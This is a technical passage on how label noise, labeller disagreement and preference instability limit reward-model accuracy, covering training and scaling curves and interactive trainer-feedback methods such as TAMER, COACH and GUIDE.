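The researchers also tested how well the majority verdict of several labellers predicted another labeller's choice. On average, no such prediction can be more accurate than the ceiling, so its accuracy gives a lower bound on the ceiling. The table shows the results for four sets of summaries, with one standard error after each figure. The last column gives the upper bound calculated from the agreement rate.

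| Summaries in the test by Stiennon and colleagues | Two labellers agree | Reward model matches a labeller | Majority of others matches a labeller | Ceiling is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, smaller policy before reinforcement learning | 68.6% ± 1.7 | 70.8% ± 1.8 | 74.4% ± 2.0 | 80% |
| Reddit, larger policy before reinforcement learning | 70.8% ± 2.6 | 69.7% ± 1.1 | 73.1% ± 2.9 | 82% |
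| Reddit, larger policy after reinforcement learning | 60.4% ± 5.9 | 62.3% ± 2.1 | 66.0% ± 7.6 | 73% |
| News articles | 66.9% ± 4.3 | 66.5% ± 1.3 | 74.5% ± 6.8 | 79% |

On news articles, the majority did 8 points better than the reward model, which suggests room for improvement, but the standard error is almost as large as the gap. The first row gives firmer evidence. If people split 80–20 on every pair, one labeller would predict another 68% of the time, a majority of three would do so 74% of the time, and a perfect predictor 80%. The measured 68.6% and 74.4% are close to these figures. If people did split this way, the reward model would be about 9 points below the 80% ceiling. However, a mixture of easy and hard pairs could produce similar measurements.

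In two of the four rows, the reward model agreed with labellers slightly more often than they agreed with each other. Both differences are within the margin of error, but it is mathematically possible for a model to exceed the labellers' agreement rate. A learning curve that levels off near that rate therefore hasn't necessarily reached the maximum possible accuracy.

The summaries in the third row, like the later outputs of Meta's chat model, were harder to tell apart, and labellers agreed on only about 60% of pairs. The reward model was also less accurate on these pairs, at 62.3%, and at least part of the drop may be because more disagreement among labellers lowers the highest accuracy a model can reach.

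### Random errors in the labels

Some comparisons have a right answer that labellers occasionally miss. Suppose they choose wrongly at random with probability $e$, and the reward model gives the right answer with probability $q$. The model matches the label if both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{observed accuracy} = q(1-e) + (1-q)e$$

With $e = 0.2$ and $q = 0.95$, the observed accuracy is $0.95 \times 0.8 + 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.77$. A model that is right 95% of the time therefore scores 77%, and a perfect model would score 80%.

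Turning the formula round gives the true accuracy:

$$q = \frac{\text{observed accuracy} - e}{1-2e}$$

The corrected accuracy depends heavily on the labellers' error rate. An observed accuracy of 66.5% is corrected to 71% if labellers err 10% of the time, 78% if they err 20% of the time and 91% if they err 30% of the time. Anyone who reports a corrected figure should therefore explain where the error rate came from.

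Agreement between labellers offers one estimate of the reward model's accuracy in the news test. If every pair had a right answer and labellers missed it independently and equally often, their 66.9% agreement rate would mean that each was wrong 21% of the time, and the reward model would be right about 78% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found that the model matched the majority verdict of several labellers on 80% of news pairs, with a standard error of 6 points. That fits the estimate, although a majority can also be wrong.

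The correction fails if people and the reward model make the same mistakes. If both overrate long answers, for example, they will often be wrong about the same pairs, and the formula will count some of these shared errors as evidence that the model is right.

Because random errors partly cancel during training, a reward model can become more accurate than the labels it learned from. On Reddit summaries from the smaller policy, the 6.7-billion-parameter model agreed with the researchers 78.0% of the time, about as often as a single labeller did (77.7%) but less often than the majority vote of labellers (84.4%). The same model agreed with single labellers 70.8% of the time. A reward model's measured accuracy thus depends partly on how consistent the test labels are. Testers can raise the highest accuracy a model can reach by collecting several labels per pair and using the majority. If people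 split 80–20, the majority of three labellers picks the more popular output 90% of the time, so the best predictor can reach 90% instead of 80%.

The error formula also works when there is no right answer. If 20% of people sincerely prefer the less popular output, $e$ is the size of that minority and $q$ is how often the reward model picks the output the majority prefers. The agreement rate is 68% either way, so it takes other evidence to tell whether a fifth of the labels are mistakes or a fifth of people have different tastes.

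### Why labels differ

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a careless labeller as one who judges a comparison properly with probability $\eta$ and otherwise flips a coin. Coin flips are wrong half the time, so a labeller who guesses on 40% of comparisons gets 20% of clear-cut cases wrong.

Checking labels against an expert's is a slow way to catch careless labellers, because careful labellers also disagree with experts on close calls. Suppose labellers and experts both split 80–20 on every pair. A fully attentive labeller will agree with an expert 68% of the time, and one who is attentive 80% of the time will agree 64.4% of the time. Telling these two apart takes about 1,900 checked comparisons if the chances of accusing a careful labeller and of clearing a careless one are each to stay below 5%.

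Liu and colleagues propose giving labellers some comparisons twice instead. In their model, even an attentive labeller effectively guesses the second time with probability $\delta$, so the two answers match with probability

$$\frac{1+\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

If $\delta$ is 0.2, the attentive labeller repeats an answer 90% of the time and the less attentive one 82% of the time. About 200 repeated comparisons are then enough to tell them apart. The method relies on knowing $\delta$, though, because a low match rate could come from inattention or from honest changes of mind.

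Removing careless labellers may do little for training. Stiennon and colleagues left out workers who often disagreed with the researchers, and the reward model didn't improve. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but keeping them was better than dropping them. Labelling errors in test data, however, directly lower measured accuracy.

The labellers may all have been paying attention and still split over the wedding-dress summaries, because the choice was ambiguous. One summary covered more of the post and the other was more accurate. The instructions listed essence above accuracy but said there were no hard and fast rules for trading them off. A stricter rule would probably have raised agreement, but only by deciding for the labellers a question on which people differ. If the aim is to learn what readers themselves prefer, such a rule would make the labels more consistent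 but less informative.

When people differ in stable ways, a reward model can be more accurate if it is given the labeller's identity. Suppose that in one pool, 80% of people always prefer short answers and 20% always prefer long ones, while in a second pool, everyone prefers the short answer 80% of the time and the long one otherwise. In either pool, two randomly chosen labellers agree 68% of the time, and an ordinary reward model, which isn't given the labeller's identity, can be right at most 80% of the time. A model given that identity could be right 100% of the time in the first pool, but still only 80% of the time in the second.

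In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's report on InstructGPT, researchers divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the left-out group and 72.4% on labellers whose other judgements were in the training data. The drop of about 3 points suggests that most of what the models learned applied across the whole pool. But the researchers had screened and trained these labellers, so the labellers' tastes may have been unusually alike. Differences between crowd workers, experts and other groups can be larger.

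The 72.4% also puts a floor under the ceiling for that pool, since no model can beat its ceiling except by luck.

A retest, in which the same person judges the same pair again, measures that person's consistency over time. It can tell the two imaginary pools apart, because people in the first would repeat their answer every time and people in the second would repeat it only 68% of the time.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest. Participants compared two chatbot answers to a question from their own chat history, one that used stored personal information about them and one that didn't. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 (68.0%). They repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first rated "much better" and 58.6% of those they had rated "slightly better".

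The overall figure of 32% is based on 75 comparisons, so its 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points, and probably more because the comparisons came from ten people. The difference between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction but could be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", and switching to that answer counted as a change, so they may have reversed their choice in fewer than 32% of comparisons.

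The bounds above would also apply to asking the same people the same question twice, if their two answers were independent and there were no ties. With a self-agreement rate of 68%, the highest possible accuracy would then be between 68% and 80%, even for a reward model that captured each person's tastes perfectly. These figures would be too high if some people remembered their earlier answers and repeated them.

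*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its reward model only on pairs with a strong preference, where the model reached 72.8% accuracy. When people were retested on strong preferences, they repeated their own choices 73.9% of the time. The model may still have had room to improve, because that rate of self-agreement allows a ceiling of up to 85%.

### Answers without a settled preference

A changed answer may also mean that the person had no real preference the first time. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many recorded preferences are artefacts of the question, and they divide answers into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion. A constructed preference is one the person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A measurement artefact comes from misreading or from a fault in the task, such as confusing instructions. The remaining answers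 express genuine preferences, some of which are still unsettled.

Researchers found 44 cases in the PRISM dataset in which one person rated the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points differently on a 100-point scale. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

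These shares describe only answers that had already proved unstable, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are. The classification also depends on the researchers' reading of each case. Someone who saw the greeting beside better alternatives one time and worse ones another could reasonably have rated it very differently. In a wider set of 683 pairs of identical or nearly identical items in PRISM, the same person's ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs.

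Wording effects are a different problem, because a reward model may learn to predict them. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, one person gave the maximum rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. If many people reacted to the wording this way, a reward model could learn the pattern, which would raise its measured accuracy without bringing it closer to what people think about reactor safety.

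The correction for random errors may not work on such data either. Labellers with above-average inconsistency gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the others, so Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness. But some link between consistency and high ratings would appear even without bias, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, and random answers average about 50.

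Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain the inconsistencies, which persist among people who passed attention checks and vary with the wording and type of content. They accept that a statistical model of noise can give each labeller a separate error rate, but think a non-attitude, where the person has no view, needs different treatment from a weak preference. If someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, training on that tendency is reasonable, but with a non-attitude there is no preference to learn.

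Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent people makes reward models better. Filtering didn't help in the summarisation study, which is a reason to doubt that it does, although the labellers in that study had detailed instructions and regular feedback.

### Estimating the ceiling from a few labels

With many labels per comparison, testers can estimate the ceiling directly by finding the majority choice for each pair and counting how often individual labels match it. With few labels, this method gives an inflated figure. Suppose people are evenly split on every pair, so the true ceiling is 50%. Three labels on one pair will be unanimous a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise. The majority therefore matches on average

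$$\tfrac14 \times 1 + \tfrac34 \times \tfrac23 = 75\%$$

of the labels, even though nobody can predict them better than by tossing a coin. The estimate is too high because each label helped to decide the majority it was then compared with.

Splitting the labellers into two groups removes the circularity. The tester finds the majority choice in one group and checks how often the other group's labels match it. In the evenly split example, they will match half the time, which is correct. If people split 80–20 and the first group has three labellers, the result will be 74%, below the true ceiling of 80%, because the majority of three people sometimes differs from the overall majority. With eleven labellers in the first group, the result rises to 79%. The method therefore tends to underestimate the ceiling.

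Inoshita used this kind of split on GoEmotions, a collection of texts that people labelled by emotion, with an average of 3.4 labellers per text. With seven emotion categories, the estimated ceiling was 74% from the observed shares of labels, but 61% after a standard correction for small samples. The classifier under test was 61% accurate, so whether it could gain another 13 points or none depended on the correction.

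Inoshita also tried to separate random errors from real ambiguity. Each labeller judges many texts and each text has several labellers, so a statistical model can estimate which people give odd answers everywhere and which texts divide everyone. Removing the estimated errors from the face-value shares raised the ceiling to 80%. After checking a range of estimates, Inoshita claimed only that at least a third of the classifier's errors were unavoidable.

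These percentages don't carry over to reward models, which learn from comparisons rather than emotion labels with seven categories. But the shortage of labels is usually worse for reward models, since most comparisons have only one. Developers need several people to judge at least a sample of the test pairs before they can estimate the ceiling. If a model appears to beat that estimate, Inoshita advises suspecting a poor estimate, leaked test labels or mismatched scoring before concluding that the model is superhuman.

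## What training curves show

A reward model that matches 70% of held-out labels when the ceiling is 80% has 10 points left to gain. Developers can try to gain them by collecting more comparisons, training a larger network or giving the network more text, and training curves help them choose. A loss curve plots the model's error during a single training run. A data curve plots the held-out accuracy of several models against the number of judgements each was trained on, and a size curve plots it against the number of parameters.

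### Loss during one run

Developers usually plot the loss on the training comparisons alongside the loss on held-out ones. Both lines typically start near 0.693, the loss from giving each output a 50% chance of being preferred, because an untrained scoring layer can't yet distinguish between the outputs. The lines should stay close together during the first pass through the data, since every training comparison is new to the model. On a second pass, the model has already been trained on those comparisons, so the training loss drops below the held-out loss.

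The gap between training and held-out accuracy reflects how much the model has memorised. If people split 80–20 on every pair and each pair has one label, a model with 95% training accuracy must have memorised individual labels, including some that record the minority view. Memorisation is no reason to stop training if held-out accuracy is still rising.

Held-out loss can get worse while held-out accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model ranks 70% of held-out pairs correctly, and the two scores in every pair differ by the same amount $g$. Its loss is

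$$L(g) = 0.7\,\log(1+e^{-g}) + 0.3\,\log(1+e^{g})$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when $g$ is about 0.85, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 70%. At $g = 2$ the loss is 0.73, higher than the 0.69 from always predicting 50%, and at $g = 3$ it is 0.95. Accuracy is 70% at all three values of $g$.

Repeated passes over the same training data tend to make a reward model overconfident. Once it ranks nearly all its training pairs correctly, it can lower the training loss further just by spreading the scores apart. On new pairs, the wider gaps make each mistake add more to the loss, even if the rankings hardly change. Dividing the scores by a constant removes much of this added loss. If held-out accuracy falls too, memorised details have started to change the rankings, which rescaling can't fix.

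Bai and colleagues made only one pass through the data in each phase of training, to limit overfitting. They also kept the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, fixed. A single run therefore shows roughly how accuracy changes with the amount of data, because the model's accuracy after 20,000 comparisons is about what a dataset of 20,000 would have given. Many developers instead shrink the learning rate towards the end of a run. A model taken from the middle of such a run is unfinished, so its accuracy would probably understate what a full run on that much data could achieve.

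### More judgements

Data curves usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each doubling of the data takes up the same distance. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Each doubling of the data added about 1.1 percentage points of held-out accuracy, so the three doublings from 8,000 to 64,000 added a little over three points.

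Bai and colleagues also found roughly straight lines on a logarithmic axis, using human labels for chatbot replies. The trend was more regular for helpfulness alone than for helpfulness and harm together, and for helpfulness they fitted a formula:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007\,\log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015\,\log\frac{D}{80{,}000}$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of comparisons. The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, doubling the data adds 1.0 point, close to the figure for summaries. If the base is 10, doubling the data adds less than half a point.

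Gains this small are easy to miss. If two models are tested on the same pairs and exactly one is right on 10% of them, it takes about 3,200 pairs to bring the 95% margin of error on the difference in accuracy down to 1.1 points. Every point on the curve also has to use the same test set, because later batches of comparisons are often harder.

The straight line may not extend to very small datasets. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on labels from a larger reward model instead of from people. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The researchers were surprised that larger models didn't need much less data to pass the threshold. They noted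 that this contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings and might be peculiar to their set-up.

The threshold at 2,000 comparisons was due to too little data rather than too few updates to the network. Gao and colleagues tested this by training for four passes instead of one, which gives the same number of updates as a single pass through four times as much data. The extra passes changed nothing, while four times the data helped substantially.

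The test has two limits. The researchers judged each reward model by the quality of the outputs it helped to select, not by its held-out accuracy. Their labels also contained no random errors, because the larger reward model always preferred the output it scored higher. With human labels, extra passes could make the model worse by causing it to memorise individual labellers' mistakes.

### Larger models

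In the summarisation study, doubling the number of parameters added about 1.8 points, and doubling the data added less. Going from 160 million to 13 billion parameters takes just over six doublings, which would add about 11 points at that rate.

The formula from the assistant study reverses the order. Doubling the data adds about twice as much accuracy as doubling the model size, whatever the base of the logarithm. Bai and colleagues asked whether to invest in more data or larger models, and the two studies together suggest that the answer depends on the task. It also depends on cost, because developers pay for a comparison once but pay for a larger reward model every time it scores an output.

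A steady average gain can also hide a jump. When Bai and colleagues trained their own models on the summarisation data, they found a fairly sharp change in behaviour between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion, and no simple formula fitted the results. They wondered whether this was because a model with 6 billion parameters had generated the data. If so, much smaller models may miss the differences between its summaries, and someone who had tested only small models would have badly misjudged what a large one could do.

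### Extending the line

At 1.1 points per doubling, gaining five more points of accuracy from the summarisation data would take 5 / 1.1 ≈ 4.5 doublings, or about 23 times as many comparisons ($2^{4.5} \approx 23$). Developers would need about 1.5 million comparisons instead of 64,832. The original set took thousands of hours of labellers' time, so the larger one would take tens of thousands.

The forecast is sensitive to the slope because the slope is in an exponent. Gaining five points would take 14 times the data at 1.3 points per doubling, and 47 times at 0.9. A training curve that spans only three doublings can't distinguish slopes this close unless the test set is very large.

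The line must also flatten, because accuracy can't pass the ceiling, which is at most 83% for these labels. A more realistic assumption is that each doubling removes a fixed share of the remaining distance to the ceiling. If a model is at 70%, the ceiling is 80% and the next doubling adds 1.1 points, that share is 11%. The doubling after that adds 11% of the remaining 8.9 points, or just under 1 point. The table shows how this changes the number of doublings needed to go from 70% to 75%.

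| Assumed ceiling | Doublings needed | Increase in data | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (straight line) | 4.5 | 23 times | 1.5 million |
| 83% | 5.5 | 45 times | 2.9 million |
| 80% | 5.9 | 62 times | 4.0 million |
| 76% | 8.8 | 460 times | 30 million |

Early on, a curve that bends toward a ceiling is almost impossible to tell from a straight line. With a ceiling of 80%, three doublings of the data add 2.95 percentage points on the bending curve and 3.3 on the straight line. A good straight-line fit over the range tested is therefore weak evidence about accuracy with 20 or 50 times the data. Estimating the ceiling from several labels per pair would improve the forecast more than adding another measurement to the curve.

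### Finding what holds accuracy back

A reward model can fall short of 100% because the labels vary, because it has seen too few of them, or because the network or its input can't capture the judgement. Write $A$ for its held-out accuracy, $C$ for the ceiling, and $A^*$ for the accuracy the same network would reach, with the same input, if it had unlimited comparisons. Then

$$1 - A = \underbrace{(1-C)}_{\text{label noise}} + \underbrace{(C-A^*)}_{\text{limits of model or input}} + \underbrace{(A^*-A)}_{\text{too little data}}$$

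If accuracy $A$ is 70%, the ceiling is 80% and $A^*$ is 76%, then 20 of the 30 missing points come from variation in the labels, 4 from the network or its input, and 6 from lack of data. Developers can measure only $A$ directly, so they have to estimate the ceiling and $A^*$ by changing one thing at a time.

**More labels per test pair** reveal the share due to noise, because they allow an estimate of the ceiling.

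**More training data** helps if the model has too few judgements to learn from. Developers can test for this without buying new labels by training the same network on a quarter, a half and all of the comparisons they have. If the last doubling still added a point of accuracy, another will probably help too. If the curve has levelled off well below the ceiling, more comparisons of the same kind won't help much.

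The shape of a training curve depends on what kind of data is added. A set of 30,000 labels can cover 30,000 pairs once or 10,000 pairs three times, and the pairs can come from many prompts or a few. A curve that has levelled off with more comparisons on the same prompts may still rise with new prompts.

**A larger model** can help test whether the network is too small, but doing better on the same 50,000 comparisons isn't enough to show that it is. Larger language models have learned more before training on human feedback, and they often learn more from each example, so the smaller model may still be able to catch up with more data. Plotting each model's performance against the amount of training data helps separate these explanations. The smaller model has probably reached its limit if its curve is flat while the larger model's is still rising, but probably hasn't if both are rising.

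Gao and colleagues trained two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters, but left them out of the results because their accuracy stayed near chance and didn't fit the trend for the others. Their small size is the most likely reason they failed, since the labels had no noise and larger models learned from the same source.

Smaller networks also lose more accuracy on one judgement when they learn another. The assistant study had fewer comparisons for harm than for helpfulness, so Bai and colleagues gave the harm comparisons more weight in the loss. Raising that weight from 1 to 10 increased the error rate on helpfulness by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion.

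**More context** may help if the reward model can't see everything the labeller could. Most of the reward models in the assistant study could read 1,024 tokens (pieces of words). In a longer conversation, a worker might choose a reply because it respected a request made at the start, which no longer fits in the model's input. Training on more comparisons would not let the model recover that request. If this is the problem, retraining the model with a longer input should raise its accuracy on long conversations. Missing input is a likely cause when networks of very different sizes all level off at the same accuracy, well below the ceiling.

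The labeller's identity is also context, but including it can raise the ceiling on the model's accuracy. How much of the error counts as noise, rather than missing input, therefore depends on what the developers are willing to give the model.

### Newer curves

More recent work covers wider ranges of data and model size, but often without human labels. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed training a reward model in two stages. In the first, it learns to recognise whether two outputs came from the same language model. This needs no human judgement, so computers can generate huge numbers of examples. In the second, it learns people's preferences from a smaller set of human rankings.

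They trained five models, with 50 million to 1 billion parameters, on the first stage and measured the held-out loss $L$ for each number of parameters $N$. The results closely followed a power law:

$$L = 0.9\,N^{-0.0425}$$

Each doubling of model size lowers the loss by about 2.9%, and going from 50 million to 1 billion parameters lowers it by about 12%. The curve has no floor, so it would eventually approach zero, which the loss on human comparisons can't do. If people split 80–20 on every pair, even a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0.50.

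A falling loss on the first stage also doesn't guarantee better predictions of human choices. Dou and colleagues built two full-sized reward models, with 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters. Extending the power law to these sizes would predict a loss about 6% lower for the larger model, but the two models predicted human preferences about equally well. On science and mathematics questions, the smaller one beat the best rival by 24.9 points and the larger one by 26.2. The researchers suspect that standard preference tests don't measure everything a reward model can do, since the larger model was clearly better for training policies. The human rankings in the second stage may also have limited both models equally.

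In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) varied the amount of data much more widely, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label the comparisons and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. They measured how much the trained model could improve a policy's outputs, not its pairwise accuracy. The largest improvement grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that curve, going from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds about three quarters as much as going from 600 to 1,200.

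For the smallest model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation between ten training runs and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so even a 500-fold range of data barely distinguishes the two. The results do rule out growth in proportion to the amount of data, which explained only 57%.

The close fit also casts some doubt on the threshold of 2,000 comparisons. A smooth curve that starts at 600 comparisons makes a long flat stretch unlikely, although only two or three of the ten runs can have used 2,000 or fewer. The networks in the 2026 study were also newer and may have needed less feedback to start improving.

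Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with noisy labels, choosing each one at random according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities. Of these labels, 33.6% differed from the noise-free ones, so even a perfect predictor would match only 66.4% of them. The models trained on them still improved as the data grew, along a similar but less regular curve. The researchers suspect that results from noisy labels follow the predicted curve closely only once there are enough comparisons for the errors to average out. They leave the same test with human preferences to future work.

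## How a trainer's way of giving feedback affects what can be predicted

The labellers in the studies so far judged finished texts, usually two at a time. Other researchers have a person, called the trainer, watch an agent act, for example in a video game, and score its actions as they happen. The trainer sees whether the agent is improving, reacts a little late, and may grow stricter or lose interest. All of this affects the feedback, so a reward model given only the agent's actions can predict it badly even when the trainer is clear about what the agent should do.

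### Feedback as a fixed function

The best-known method of this kind is TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published in 2009. It learns a function $H$ that predicts the trainer's feedback $f$ from the agent's state $s$ (the situation it is in, such as the positions of nearby enemies) and its action $a$:

$$\hat H(s,a) \approx f$$

After each signal from the trainer, TAMER adjusts the function to reduce the squared error. The agent takes whichever action has the highest predicted feedback. It doesn't add up the feedback it might get later, because the method assumes that trainers already take long-term consequences into account (Karalus and Lindner, 2021, *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations*). For example, a trainer might praise a step away from a treasure because the path leads round a wall, so the agent doesn't have to plan the route itself.

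In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) make the same assumption for a simulated trainer, a network that takes over giving feedback when the person stops. They assume that human feedback follows a mapping $H(s,a) = f$ from a state $s$ and an action $a$ to a feedback value $f$. The mapping leaves out the time of the feedback, the agent's recent success and the trainer's earlier signals, so the network always predicts the same feedback for the same action in the same state.

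Suppose an agent turns left at the same junction in a maze 100 times. The trainer gives +1 for the first 40 turns, because the agent is at least moving, and −1 for the next 60, because by then it should know the shorter way. A model that receives only the state and action must make the same prediction every time. The most accurate one is −1, which is right 60% of the time. A larger network can't do better, because its input is still identical on every visit. If the model is trained on squared error, it will settle on the average, −0.2, a value the trainer never gave. A model that also receives the number of earlier visits can learn that the feedback changes after the fortieth and predict it correctly every time.

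The result depends on how testers hold out data. If they hold out visits at random, the fixed model will be right on about 60% of them. If they train it on the first 60 visits and test it on the last 40, the training data will contain 40 positive signals and 20 negative ones, so the model will predict +1 and be wrong every time. The second test is closer to real use, since a simulated trainer is used only after the person has left. A model that counts visits could also fail this kind of test if the trainer's standards changed again after the training data ended.

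A scripted teacher is a program that generates feedback from a known rule. If that rule depends only on the state and action, this problem does not arise, and $H$ can in principle reach 100%. High accuracy on a scripted teacher's feedback therefore shows that the network can learn a fixed rule, but not whether people follow one.

Trainers do change what they reward. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020), museum visitors used TAMER to train an agent in a version of Super Mario Bros. They first taught it to run to the right, which finishes the level and earns the most points. Later they tried to teach more complex behaviour, such as picking up mushrooms, which earns no points. To do this, they had to make the agent unlearn running right, and its scores fell. Zhang and colleagues also note that people's criteria often change during training, but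 their simulated trainer has no input from which it could learn such changes.

### Late feedback

A trainer needs time to see what the agent did, judge it and respond. If the agent acts twice a second and the trainer takes a second to respond, the agent will have taken two more actions by the time the feedback arrives.

TAMER handles this with a probability distribution $p$ for the delay. If an action took place between $u$ and $v$ seconds before the signal, its share of the credit is the probability that the trainer was responding to it:

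$$\text{credit} = \int_u^v p(x)\,dx$$

Deep TAMER, a later version that uses a neural network, treats every feedback delay between 0.2 and 4 seconds as equally likely. Each signal is therefore spread over about eight half-second actions, and each action gets at most 13% (0.5/3.8) of the credit. When Zhang and colleagues ran their own version of Deep TAMER for comparison, they shortened the window to between 0.2 and 1 second in two fast games, which raises the largest share to 63%.

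GUIDE moved all feedback back by a fixed time, 2 seconds in a bowling game and 1 second in the two fast games. These delays came from preliminary tests on the researchers themselves and were the same for all 50 trainers. Suppose a fixed delay attaches 30% of a trainer's signals to the wrong action, and half of those actions deserved the same feedback anyway. Then 15% of the labels are wrong, and a model that correctly predicted the trainer's opinion of every action would still match only 85% of the labels.

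The share of misplaced signals probably differs from trainer to trainer. In one of the fast games, a form of hide-and-seek, Zhang and colleagues found a link between trainers' reflexes and their agents' success. They suggest that faster responses match feedback to actions more accurately. If so, the same software can be more accurate for some trainers than for others.

### What silence means

In the Mario study, the agent learned only when the trainer pressed a key. Robert Loftin and colleagues argued that a trainer's silence can be informative too, depending on the trainer's feedback strategy. This is the rule, conscious or not, that the trainer follows in deciding when to respond. A reward-focused trainer praises good actions and usually stays silent after bad ones, while a punishment-focused trainer criticises bad actions and usually stays silent after good ones.

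Suppose half of an agent's actions are right, and a reward-focused trainer praises 80% of the right ones and criticises 10% of the wrong ones. The trainer is silent after 20% of right actions and 90% of wrong ones, so the probability that an action was right, given silence, is

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.9} \approx 18\%$$

For a punishment-focused trainer with the opposite habits, it is 82%. A model that doesn't know the strategy can't tell which of these applies.

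Ignoring silence can also make accuracy look better than it is. About 89% of the reward-focused trainer's signals are praise, so a model that predicts praise for every action would match 89% of the signals without having learned anything about which actions are right. If testers count silence as a third response, the same model is correct only 40% of the time. A model that could tell right actions from wrong ones would reach 85% by predicting praise after right actions and silence after wrong ones.

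Loftin and colleagues built an algorithm that infers what the trainer wants partly from when the trainer gives no feedback. According to Li and colleagues, it learned faster in experiments than algorithms that treat feedback as a numerical reward.

Silence may also mean that the trainer is tired. In the Mario study, the amount of feedback rose early in training and then dropped sharply, as it had in earlier TAMER studies. A model that treated all of this later silence as approval would fail to distinguish trainers who had lost interest from trainers who were satisfied.

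How much feedback a trainer gives can depend on how well the agent is doing. In an experiment by Knox and colleagues, a program made the agent behave worse whenever the trainer gave feedback less often. Trainers responded with more feedback, but the agents performed worse. Researchers who try to get more labels this way may therefore change what the labels mean.

### Feedback relative to current behaviour

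COACH, a method that James MacGlashan and colleagues published in 2017, assumes that a trainer's feedback depends on the agent's current policy. Trainers are supposed to compare each action with what the agent would normally do in that state. The difference is called the advantage:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$, and $V(s)$ is the average value of the actions the agent currently chooses, weighted by how often it chooses each one. As the agent learns to take the best action every time, praise for that action shrinks to zero.

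A fixed function can badly misrepresent such feedback. Suppose an agent can take three actions, worth 10, 5 and 0. At first it takes the best action 10% of the time, the middle one 60% and the worst 30%, so the average value is 4. The trainer gives +6 for the best action, +1 for the middle one and −4 for the worst.

After 100 steps the agent switches to the best action and takes it for the next 400. The average value is now 10, so the trainer gives 0 each time. Over the whole session, the average feedback is $(10 \times 6 + 400 \times 0)/410 \approx 0.15$ for the best action and 1 for the middling one. A model of the form $H(s,a)$ trained on all the data would rank the middling action first, even though the trainer never made a mistake. A model that also received the agent's policy at each step could learn that the zeros came from an agent that was already doing well.

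This reversal depends on recording the zeros. GUIDE's interface would record them because it collects a value at every step. TAMER, as used in the Mario study, would skip them, so the best action would average +6.

Karalus and Lindner wrote in 2021 that it was an open question whether TAMER's or COACH's assumption fits people better. Developers can test this on their own trainers by storing the agent's recent score and its probability of choosing each action alongside the feedback. If a model with these extra inputs predicts later feedback better than a model without them, the trainers are probably responding to the agent's progress.

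### GUIDE's simulated trainer

Zhang and colleagues recruited 50 adults with no previous knowledge of the games or the algorithms. Each trained agents in a bowling game, a search for treasure in a maze, and hide-and-seek. Trainers moved a mouse over a window to show how well the agent was doing, instead of pressing keys for good and bad. This gave a value on a continuous scale at every step.

During the ten minutes of human feedback in each game, the simulated trainer learned to predict these values from the agent's visual observation and action. In the maze games, the observation was a stack of three consecutive images showing the parts of the maze the agent had explored so far. The simulated trainer could therefore use recent movement, but it had no direct information about how long training had lasted or how often the agent had succeeded.

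Training minimised $\lVert f-\hat f\rVert_2$, the Euclidean distance between the actual and predicted feedback. Over a batch, this is the square root of the summed squared errors, so minimising it also minimises the squared error. The researchers held out one trajectory in five and used the loss on these to decide when to stop training. Because this loss influenced the choice of model, it would be a slightly optimistic estimate of the error on new trajectories. The held-out trajectories also came from the ten minutes when the trainer was present, so we can't tell from them whether the trainer's standards would have changed in the next ten.

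The evidence on accuracy is qualitative. Zhang and colleagues plotted predictions for unseen trajectories and concluded that the network generalises and can provide effective feedback in a person's place. These plots can show whether predictions rise and fall at plausible moments. Comparing the network's average error with the error from always predicting the trainer's average feedback value would show how much the network had learned, especially if the comparison used the last few trajectories of a session.

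After the person stopped, the agents trained for another ten minutes with the simulated trainer. In the two maze games, they reached success rates up to 30 percentage points higher than agents that used the same learning algorithm without human feedback. In bowling, all the methods performed about equally well.

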